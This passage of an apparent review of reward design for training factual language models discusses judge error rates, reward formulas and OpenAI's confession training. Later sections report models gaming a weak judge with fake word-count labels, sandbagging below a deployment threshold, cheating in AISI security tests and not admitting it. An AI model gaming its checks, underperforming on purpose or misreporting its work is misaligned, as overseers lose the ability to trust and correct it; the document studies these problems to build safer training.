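| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
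| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 | 51.2 | 3.6 |

If answers meet 276 of 1,000 criteria and miss 724, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits 103 of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 68 of the met ones. It makes more false positives only because more criteria are unmet; its error rate is higher on met criteria, at 24.6 percent versus 14.2 percent. At those rates, false negatives would outnumber false positives if the answers met more than about 40 percent of the criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite the unconverted figures, 10.3 and 6.8 percent of all verdicts, as evidence that rubric judges mostly err by accepting, but that conclusion can't be tested without knowing the share of criteria met. GPT-4o-mini's results on science prompts support it better. There, false positives are 19.8 percent of verdicts and false negatives 4.4 percent, which convert to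 error rates of 27.3 percent on unmet criteria and 15.9 percent on met ones under the same assumption.

Agreement can be just as misleading. A scorer that rejected everything would agree with the panel 72.4 percent of the time here, well ahead of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50 percent. Error rates measured on small samples are also imprecise. A false positive rate of 14 percent measured on 100 unmet criteria has a margin of error of about 7 points, and more if many of the criteria come from the same few responses.

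The trusted verdicts also need checking. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using macro-F1. In medicine, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. So GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. GPT-4o-mini was closer to them than the table suggests, though this comparison is rough because the table uses different measures and responses. The panel's members agreed with one another on 95 to 97 percent of verdicts, which is a reason to suspect that they share some mistakes.

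### Why more judges add little

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 uncorrelated judges. Adding more would hardly help, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

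All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may have had wrong reference labels, which would make good judges appear to fail together. But 51 percent of the mistakes on these items were wrong answers of "contradiction", which looks more like a shared bias. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make, and a policy that learns to trigger such a mistake will get a wrong score from the panel. The correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so a developer can gain more by choosing judges that fail on different items than by adding judges.

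### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to training value

A scorer that does better on a fixed test doesn't always train a better policy. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to decide whether a response's final answer matches the reference. The 7-billion-parameter version judged 97.5 percent of test answers correctly, compared with 65.9 percent for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with xVerify as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with Math-Verify.

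One reason may be that the test included types of question that Math-Verify handles badly. On mathematics alone, the gap was much smaller, at 96.4 against 86.7 percent. Another reason may be that the policy learned to put its final answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which should eliminate many of the false negatives.

Rule-based checking only works if the answer has a form the rules can handle. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained the same small model with rule-based and model-based checkers, and found that a strong model-based checker became very important on data that was harder to verify. It also reports that Math-Verify agreed with the correct label on only 5.95 percent of 168 difficult items. That figure is a poor guide to Math-Verify's accuracy in ordinary use, because the test's builders picked items on which it disagreed with a strong model.

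*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* shows a clearer mismatch between a scorer's benchmark results and the policy it trains. Its checklist judge did worse than Skywork-27B, a specialized reward model, on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, scoring 80.7 against 89.9 on difficult conversations and 88.5 against 98.1 on reasoning. But the judge trained a better policy for following detailed instructions. The share of prompts on which the policy met every constraint rose from 71.4 to 75.3 percent with the checklist, and fell to 69.5 percent with Skywork. The Skywork policy did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, winning 44.8 percent of comparisons to the checklist policy's 36.2 percent. So the better scorer depends on what the policy is for, and a single benchmark score isn't enough to identify it.

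RewardBench also doesn't test whether a scorer can tell apart the responses that a particular policy generates. In one example, the same 72-billion-parameter judge, without a checklist, gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

Test accuracy is more informative when the test resembles the training task. Zhao and colleagues also trained a policy with their weaker scorer, which had only the reinforcement stage and a test accuracy of 73.5 percent. The policy still improved, but fewer of its answers reached the top three labels than with the 83.9 percent scorer. This comparison covers only two scorers and one policy.

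Even a well-matched test can go out of date as the policy changes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had language models judge answers from 15 other models without a reference answer. The judges were worse at rejecting mistakes from stronger models, probably because those mistakes look more convincing. The trend held for different prompts and for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering models got stronger.

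The total number of false positives may still fall, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. If it were wrong on 100 of 1,000 answers instead of 600, the judge would wrongly credit 83 answers instead of 192. But 83% of its mistakes would then receive full reward, up from 32%. These figures compare different models, so they are only indirect evidence about a single policy that improves during training.

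Training can also reveal errors that no fixed set of answers contains. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on fixed sets of mathematical answers but much easier for a policy to exploit, particularly when the checkers had been fine-tuned. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and testing model-based scorers with responses written to fool them.

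## Turning many verdicts into one reward

After the scorer judges a response, a formula combines the verdicts into the single number that GRPO compares across the group. Every formula sets how much a false claim counts relative to a missing fact, whether or not the developer considered that tradeoff.

### The formulas on one example

The Eiffel Tower answer has a precision p of 0.75 and a coverage c of 0.4. The usual way to combine them is the harmonic mean, called F1:

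F1 = 2pc / (p + c) = 0.6 / 1.15 = 0.52

F1 stays closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is zero if either of them is zero.

Mahmoud and colleagues score a response by adding the weights of the positive criteria it meets to the sizes of the negative weights it avoids, then dividing by the total size of all the weights. The four-criterion rubric from earlier has weights of +2 for the date, +1 for the world's fair, +2 for the height and −3 for the false claim about the tallest structure. The example answer scores 2 out of 8, or 0.25. An empty response scores 3 out of 8, or 0.375, because it avoids the false claim. The policy would therefore get a higher reward for writing nothing than for writing the example answer. Subtracting the penalty instead doesn't fix this, because the example answer then scores −1 and the empty response scores 0. A developer can catch this problem before training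 by scoring an empty response.

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if no claim is false and 0 otherwise, so the example answer gets 0. The last formula in the comparison comes from a customer-support agent described below:

p(0.3 + 0.7c) = 0.75 × 0.58 = 0.435

Three other answers show how the formulas differ. One deletes the false claim, one says only that the tower is in Paris, and one keeps the false claim but adds the three missing facts.

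| Formula | Original answer | False claim deleted | Only "in Paris" | Three facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Coverage | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Weighted rubric | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c) | 0.435 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.86 |

Precision and the all-or-nothing reward both score the single sentence about Paris as highly as the corrected answer. Coverage does not reward deleting the false claim. The rubric gives the corrected and expanded answers the same score, because the penalty of 3 happens to equal the combined weights for the height and the world's fair.

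### Paying only for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models with an all-or-nothing reward. A verifier model checks the whole response against retrieved documents for contradictions. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none. Scoring was two to four times faster than with VeriScore, the claim-by-claim pipeline described earlier, because the verifier doesn't split the response into claims.

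They defend this design by arguing that partial credit encourages a policy to make small stylistic changes that raise the score slightly without making the answer more accurate. GRPO can make the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 produce the same advantages as the earlier Eiffel Tower scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Differences as small as 0.01 may be only scorer noise.

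If an answer is rewarded only when all its claims are true, long answers rarely earn the reward. When each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77 percent of the time, and one with fifty claims only 8 percent. This rule also gives an answer with 45 true claims out of 50 the same reward as one with none.

Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the trained models made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 76.2 percent to 45.8 percent with the all-or-nothing reward and to 51.7 percent with VeriScore as the reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, the test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4 percent with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8 percent with VeriScore. On short questions, where the model could say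 "I don't know", wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent.

Two safeguards probably helped to keep the answers long. A KL penalty held the policy near the starting model, and the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10 percent. The all-or-nothing reward also differs from VeriScore in more than its lack of partial credit. Its verifier penalizes only contradictions, so unlike VeriScore, it doesn't penalize a true but obscure fact or an invented detail that no document mentions. That leniency may explain the better result as much as the lack of partial credit does.

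### Meta's reward for long factual answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) kept partial credit and tried to account for what precision doesn't measure. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering open-ended factual questions, and report that a policy rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one claim and an answer with fifty both have perfect precision if every claim is true, but a model can get one claim right far more easily than fifty.

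Rewarding detail as well still left the policy free to pad its answers with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, its answer to "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified Wildes as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise, but almost none of it was about Wildes. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article.

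Their reward has a term for each problem:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the evidence supports. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote for the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. A response in the wrong format gets −1. With λ at 0.01 and μ at 0.1, the Eiffel Tower answer scores 0.6 for precision and 0.014 for detail. If the judge prefers it, it gets another 0.1, for a total of 0.71.

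An answer whose only claim is true has a precision of 1.0, while one that gets 45 of 50 claims right has a precision of 0.9, so plain precision ranks the short answer higher. In Meta's reward, the first term is 1/2 (0.5) for the short answer and 45/51 (0.88) for the long one. Adding the detail term at λ = 0.01 raises these to 0.51 and 0.92. Even if the judge picks only the short answer, its reward rises to just 0.61, still below the long answer's.

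Most of this reversal comes from the 1 in the denominator, which the paper introduces only to avoid dividing by zero. With the 1 there, adding a claim raises the expected first term whenever the claim's chance of being true is greater than F/(T + 1). After one true claim, the next needs a better than 50 percent chance, and after nine out of nine, better than 90 percent. Plain precision is already at its maximum when every claim is true, so adding another cannot raise it.

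The original VeriScore code took about two minutes per response, too slow to score answers during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues extracted claims from all the sentences at once, ran the web searches in parallel and verified the claims in batches, which cut the average time to under five seconds. The extraction and verification models alone used 32 H100 GPUs.

They trained with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

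| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
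| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The main model was trained for precision and relevance. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers contained 23 percent more supported claims. The weight on the detail term, λ, was zero for this model, so that term didn't cause the increase in supported claims.

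The precision-only run also made answers more detailed, although rewarding precision is said to shorten them. The formula may explain this, since even that run used F/(T + 1) rather than plain precision. Answers did get shorter earlier in the project, when the team fine-tuned the model on whichever of its own sampled answers had the highest plain precision. Supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

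The model trained for precision and detail had the best precision in the table and more supported claims than the main model, but the judge rated its answers lowest. The researchers found that it had padded them with true general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who measured only factuality would have picked this model. The relevance term corrected the problem but lowered precision by about six points.

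The final evaluation used the original VeriScore code and a different judge, GPT-4o, so the gains don't depend on one scorer. But no people checked the answers, and training and evaluation used the same basic method of extracting claims and searching the web.

### T-Tech's customer-support agent

T-Tech's study *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested its reward on live customers. The team built an agent that answers bank customers' questions about referral bonuses. They had thousands of replies written by human operators, but operators can see records that the agent can't. An agent trained to copy those replies would learn to state things it had no way of knowing.

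The team therefore had a GPT-5.2 agent called Walker split 2,760 operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and check each against the company's knowledge base and the customer records available to the agent. Walker could fully verify 74.8 percent of the claims. About half of the rest depended on missing or incomplete customer data, and the others on undocumented product rules or procedures. The team had tuned Walker to over-report gaps. On 100 test examples, it found 90 percent of the real gaps, but only 66 percent of the gaps it flagged were real. If those rates hold generally, the unverifiable share of claims is closer to a fifth than a quarter.

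Editors used the unverified claims to find gaps in the knowledge base. The team used the verified claims as the list of required facts for measuring coverage, and measured precision against whatever the agent had looked up while answering. Letting an agent choose its own evidence is risky on the open web, but this one could search only customer records and a small, curated set of documents.

They then trained Qwen3.6-27B with a series of rewards and tested each version on 500 conversations that the company's old chatbot had failed to handle. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of text answers that a GPT-5.5 judge flagged for an unsupported claim, a distortion of the evidence or a broken response rule. Intent match is the share of outcomes that addressed what the customer needed.

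| Reward | Hallucination rate (%) | Intent match (%) | Answered in text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| Precision | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4 | 89.4 | 81.6 |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| F1, all operator claims | 39.1 | 72.6 | 81.2 |
| F1, verified claims | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| F1 with a retrieval bonus | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
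| The same, with a penalty for breaking rules | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| p(0.3 + 0.7c) in place of F1 | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Specific checks in place of the general rule penalty | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 |
| Final reward, with length and format penalties | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

Training on coverage made the agent hallucinate more than the untrained model. Training on precision cut hallucinations to about a third of the original rate, but the agent became evasive and addressed the customer's need much less often. Training on F1 gave results between the two. With either coverage or F1 as the reward, counting only verified claims reduced hallucinations by about six points, because the agent no longer earned credit for repeating facts it couldn't look up.

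The F1 policy had almost stopped searching the knowledge base and was answering from memorized patterns. To prevent this, the team added a bonus of 0.2pq, where q is the share of the relevant sections that the agent opened. Because the bonus is multiplied by p, the agent earns little for opening a document and then making things up. Doubling the bonus to 0.4pq made hallucinations more common again, at 30.7 percent. The researchers suggest that the total reward then reached its cap of 1 too easily, which gave the agent less reason to improve its answer.

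The Eiffel Tower example shows the reason for replacing F1. Under F1, deleting the false claim raises the reward from 0.52 to 0.57, while adding one missing fact raises it to 0.69, a gain about three times as large. Under p(0.3 + 0.7c), either change raises the reward from 0.435 to about 0.58. This formula also gives a grounded answer some credit when it contains none of the required facts, whereas F1 gives it zero. In the experiment, the switch reduced hallucinations from 17.2 to 12.3 percent and left intent match roughly unchanged.

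The full reward is:

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × w_rule × w_traj

The factor w_rule falls from 1 toward 0.4 as violations add up. It covers ten checks based on experts' comments about 674 of the agent's answers, plus a penalty for missing what the customer wanted. One check is whether the agent confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The second factor, w_traj, reduces the reward for overlong or malformed output. Coverage can't exceed a separate score for how well the answer meets the customer's need, except when the agent honestly declines an unanswerable request.

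The rule penalty reduced hallucinations by 9.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the new formula. However, the hallucination judge also counted broken rules, so the reward directly targeted part of what the test measured. The ten checks raised intent match by ten points, more than any change to how precision and coverage were combined.

The main comparison was with a supervised agent, the same base model trained to imitate filtered answers from GPT-5.5. Its hallucination rate was 13.6 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the agent trained with the final reward. The supervised agent also answered in text far less often, in 60.2 percent of conversations compared with 88.9 percent. Both agents therefore gave roughly eight flagged answers per hundred conversations, but the agent trained with the reward gave many more unflagged ones. The supervised agent scored higher on intent match, 80.4 percent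 to 71.5 percent.

#### The live tests

In a nine-day trial, the team randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five systems:

| System | Closed without a human operator (%) | Change in operator time per customer (%) | Critical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 63.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2 | −29.2 | – |
| Supervised training | 82.2 | −26.9 | 3.1 |
| Style-matching reward | 78.6 | −11.0 | 2.8 |
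| Final reward | 84.4 | −28.6 | 0.9 |

A second randomized test, with about 17,500 conversations in each group, compared the final agent with the old chatbot alone. The share of conversations closed without an operator rose from 63.3 to 80.8 percent. A conversation can close without the problem being solved, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1 to 28.9 percent. Satisfaction ratings were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

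The 17.5-point gain came from the whole system, including the new knowledge base and tools. The nine-day trial better shows what the reward contributed, because the supervised agent had the same tools. In that trial, the reward improved automation by only about two points but made a larger difference to accuracy. Experts found unsupported claims in 0.6 percent of answers from the agent trained with the reward, compared with 5.0 percent for the supervised agent.

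The style-matching reward was meant to make answers more helpful by making them resemble good operator replies. It replaced coverage in the F1 formula with a mixture of two scores, weighted 70 percent for following an operator's structure, detail and tone and 30 percent for meeting the customer's need. Offline, a judge checking answers against templates preferred the agent trained on this reward to the final agent in 74.2 percent of comparisons that weren't ties. The judge agreed reasonably well with human raters, but in live use the style-matching agent closed fewer conversations than either of the other trained models.

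Offline tests had already found a hallucination rate of 23.5 percent for the style-trained agent, nearly three times the final agent's. The trial shows that a calibrated judge of style poorly predicted which agent would resolve more requests. It doesn't show that matching style caused the harm, because the style-trained agent also lacked the precision-led formula and the ten checks.

### Asking only for what the model knows

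T-Tech's coverage list left out facts that the agent couldn't look up. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a model that answers from memory. If a checklist includes facts that the model never learned, it can earn credit for them only by guessing. The paper's method, KLCF, builds the checklist from what the model already outputs.

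Before training, the base model answers each question, and another model checks its claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become that question's checklist. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness model, which estimates the probability that a claim is true without looking anything up. During training, the main part of the reward is:

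κ·recall + λ·checklist precision + μ·truthfulness

Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, counted only over the items the answer mentions. Truthfulness is the average probability over all its claims. The best weights for the three terms were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the five required facts were the checklist and the truthfulness model averaged 0.75, the Eiffel Tower answer would earn 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.725. Its checklist precision is perfect because the false claim contradicts nothing on the list, so that claim can lower the reward only through the truthfulness term.

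Neither half of the reward improved both recall and precision on its own. On one set of questions, the base model had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.44. Training on the checklist alone left both almost unchanged. Training on truthfulness alone raised precision to 0.72 but cut recall to 0.37, which is the loss of detail that Meta's team described. The truthfulness term here was a plain average, with nothing added to the denominator. The combined reward gave a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.55.

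KLCF also takes only about 2 seconds per response, compared with 11 for a parallel version of VeriScore, because it does no searching during training. However, its checklist reflects the model's knowledge rather than the reader's needs. If the base model never mentions the height of the Eiffel Tower, an answer that omits it can still have perfect recall.

### Crediting the words that made the claim

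Basic GRPO applies one advantage to a whole response, so it reinforced the false claim in the Eiffel Tower answer, which earned +0.45. The scorer had identified the claim as false, but averaging the verdicts discarded that information. Two methods from 2026 use the verdicts on individual claims.

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CorVer, which assigns a reward to each sentence. In place of the usual scorer, it uses a method that needs much less compute. A small model picks out the subject and object of each sentence, and an index counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets −0.2 for no matches, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to nineteen and +0.1 for twenty or more. Every token in the sentence receives that amount on top of a reward for the whole response, which depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. In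 the researchers' hand check of 700 sentences, 24 percent of those with no matches were correct, compared with 81 percent of those with at least twenty.

An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B isolates the effect of assigning credit by sentence. Without the Wikipedia counts, average accuracy over five question sets was 32.6 percent. Averaging the sentence rewards into one score per response raised it to 35.5 percent, and applying them to the individual sentences raised it to 37.7 percent. A little under half of the gain came from applying the rewards sentence by sentence. On two Qwen models, training took 1 hour 49 minutes on average, compared with about 10 hours for a method that checks each sentence with a neural verifier.

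CorVer's counts are a crude substitute for a verdict because they don't capture the relation between subject and object. A sentence denying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would normally score as well as one asserting it. The correctness reward reduces this problem, but only for questions with a known answer. The factual precision of the reasoning rose only slightly, from 83.7 to 85.0 percent.

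In *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o splits the policy's reasoning into claims and records which tokens each claim came from. A verifier then compares each claim with the evidence and gives it a score r from −1 (unsupported) to +1 (supported).

FARCA also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score changes a lot, the verdict probably rested on that sentence. If it barely moves, the verifier may have been relying on how plausible the claim sounded. In a pilot study, three different verifiers were all more accurate on claims whose scores changed more. FARCA turns the size of the change into a weight w between 0 and 1, and calculates the advantage for the claim's tokens from the response's advantage A:

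(1 − w)·A + w·r·|A|

The verifier might score the false claim in the answer with an advantage of +0.45 at −0.8. If removing the key sentence moves the score to 0, w is 0.96 under the paper's settings, and the advantage for the claim's tokens becomes −0.33. Training then makes the false claim less likely while still reinforcing the rest of the answer. If removing the sentence doesn't change the score, w is 0.31 and the advantage is +0.20, so training still reinforces the claim, but less strongly.

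That caution makes FARCA better suited to correcting claims that the evidence contradicts than to discouraging pure invention. When a policy invents a detail that no document mentions, there is no key sentence to remove, so the score will usually stay about the same and the verdict will get a low weight.

On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, FARCA averaged 25.4 on four factuality tests, compared with 23.6 for the best earlier method. Spreading the credit over whole sentences lowered the average to 24.4, and so did trusting every verdict equally. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. FARCA also beat ordinary GRPO by ten points on a mathematics test, although the fact-checking applied only to the factual questions. The method doesn't obviously explain that gain, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed to the factuality results too.

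## Rewarding a model for accurate claims about its own response

The claims to score can come from the response, from a developer's list, or from a report that the policy writes about its own response, such as a statement that it followed all the instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls such a report a confession and describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that OpenAI trained to write honest ones.

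### How confession training works

The policy first answers the prompt, and the usual rewards score the answer. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer rather than the user, then asks the policy to report on that answer. In the report, the policy lists everything the answer should have done, including what the prompt only implied, and assesses whether the answer did each one. It also notes any ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

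A separate reward model scores the report on how complete its list is, how accurate its assessments are and how well it covers the uncertainties. That score affects only the training of the report, so an admission can't change the answer's reward.

Suppose a user asks for an accurate description of the Eiffel Tower in under twenty words, including its height, and the policy gives the example answer from earlier. That answer has 23 words, leaves out the height and wrongly calls the tower the tallest structure in the world. The report might make these claims:

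| Claim in the report | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| The answer should have had under twenty words, and it didn't | Yes |
| The answer should have given the height, and it didn't | Yes |
| The answer should have been accurate, and it was | No |

The answer loses reward for breaking the word limit and omitting the height, but the report gains reward for disclosing both failures. The third claim is wrong but may be sincere, since a model that has learned a false fact about the tower will probably rely on it in both the answer and the report. OpenAI describes the reward as one for honesty, but the reward model can only judge whether the report looks accurate, so a sincere mistake can lose as much reward as a lie.

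Confession training doesn't need labels showing which instructions an answer violated, so *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the OpenAI team, proposes adding confession training to all of a model's reinforcement learning tasks, not just special tests of honesty.

### Why honesty might earn more

If a policy can fool the model that scores its answers, it could presumably fool the model that scores its reports too. Barak and colleagues accept this, but argue that honesty is usually still the easier way to earn the report's reward. In their example, the policy has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of passing it by tricking the judge. Tricking the judge earns more reward on average, so training will favor it.

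The odds are different for the report. An honest admission earns more than a false denial as long as the judge credits true admissions more often than false denials. Even if the judge also accepts false denials half the time, it only has to verify true admissions more than half the time.

The separation between the two rewards is essential here. Suppose that each reward is worth 1, and that the judge accepts an honest admission 90 percent of the time. The table gives the total expected reward for a policy that has tried to trick the judge:

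| Training rule | Admits the trick | Denies the trick |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards are separate | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| An admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Under the second rule, denial pays better even though the judge is just as good at recognizing an honest report.

Barak and colleagues expect judges to accept most honest admissions because the policy can supply evidence, such as the line of code it wrote to recognize a particular test. Checking one stated fault is easier for the judge than searching the whole answer for every possible fault. Barak and colleagues expect this to work best when the violation is blatant and deliberate.

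Rewarding accurate reports works less well when a violation is hard to see and hard to explain. Suppose a judge misses a subtle shortcut 99 percent of the time when the report omits it, but misinterprets an accurate description of it 10 percent of the time. The report then gets credit 99 percent of the time if it omits the shortcut, but only 90 percent of the time if it describes it. A report could list a few trivial faults and still look complete, because the judge can't penalize an omission it doesn't detect.

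The policy also has to recognize that it did something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess honestly more often when the violation came from confusion than when it was intentional. The format limits what a confession can reveal too, since a model might answer every question in the report honestly and still omit a problem that no question covers. Asking for implied instructions as well as explicit ones can bring more problems into the report, but the policy still decides what was implied.

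The same model can produce both the answer and the confession, even when the two are rewarded separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training then changes the parameters that produce the answers, which could in theory make the answers worse. Its method puts the reporting behavior in a small set of added parameters, which are switched off while the model answers. Using one model for both may also help, because the policy can draw on the internal computations that produced the answer when it writes the confession, including any that it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues haven't yet measured how much this helps.

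### The judge that couldn't count words

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. For example, one asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words.

The judge was bad at counting, and the policy learned to exploit this by writing the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", regardless of the real count. The judge became worse at detecting failures as training went on. According to OpenAI, the answers' accuracy appeared to rise when measured by the weak judge but fell when measured by a stronger evaluator.

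The confessions became more accurate over the same period. In its confession about the chef's letter, the policy mentioned the labels, wrote that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words, and marked the instruction as failed. By the end of training, it reported nearly 100 percent of its failures. Barak and colleagues report that accuracy was also high on compliant answers, where a policy that confessed to everything would be wrong, and that it was higher for the confessions than for the judge's own verdicts.

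This is good evidence that a scorer too weak to train a model's answers can still train its reports about them. But the task was favorable, because a word count has a definite right answer, the policy can find it by counting, and the judge can check an admission by looking at a single sentence. An admission that a medical answer gave too little weight to a rare side effect would be much harder to verify.

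Neither of OpenAI's posts gives word-count results for a policy trained without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from that reward. How deliberate the trick was is also unclear. The policy's reasoning about the chef's letter included a remark that exact counts were hard to ensure and should be approximated, so some of the false labels may have been rough estimates that the judge happened to reward.

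### What the 4.4 percent measures

OpenAI also tested the confession-trained model on tasks that differ from its training data and tend to provoke hacking, hallucination, scheming and broken instructions. It classified each case by whether the answer complied and whether the confession admitted a violation. Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases.

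The 4.4 percent figure is a share of all cases, including those without a violation, as are the error figures published for rubric scorers. If the model broke an instruction in 80 percent of cases, it failed to confess 5.5 percent of its violations, but if it broke one in 20 percent of cases, it failed to confess 22 percent. The figure is also an average, so confessions may have done badly on a particular test.

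OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This is encouraging for developers worried about deception, but it limits how well confessions can find factual errors, because a model can't report an error it doesn't recognize. Catching the false claim about the world's tallest structure would still require a scorer with access to evidence.

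Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because its confessions rarely reported bad behavior even before training. When it had behaved badly, training made its confessions more likely to list the behavior as a failure to meet an objective and less likely to express uncertainty about whether the behavior had occurred. That could mean the model had become more honest, or just more thorough and more likely to give a definite verdict.

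Confessions seemed to get worse on one test where the model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50 percent. This gives a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold, which is what made the behavior worrying.

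The reasoning a model writes before answering can contain information that its confession omits. Barak and colleagues gave monitoring models a confession, the reasoning, or both. The monitors often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes improved the results. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a confession isn't meant to cover because it reports broken instructions.

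### What models report without this training

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a less encouraging result in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In the institute's security tests, every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. An automated monitor looked for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software.

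When AISI asked the models about their behavior, including whether they had done anything suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge these attempts. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but called it permitted, and AISI says they may have misunderstood the rules. AISI concludes that asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable way to detect cheating.

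This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's result, because the two settings differ in several ways:

| | OpenAI's stress tests | AISI's security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training to report violations | Yes, with a separate reward | None reported |
| Request | A structured report on every instruction | Questions about the model's behavior |
| Cases counted | All, including those without a violation | Attempts at cheating that the monitor had detected |
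| Main result | 4.4 percent were unconfessed violations | Models called their cheating wrong less than half the time |

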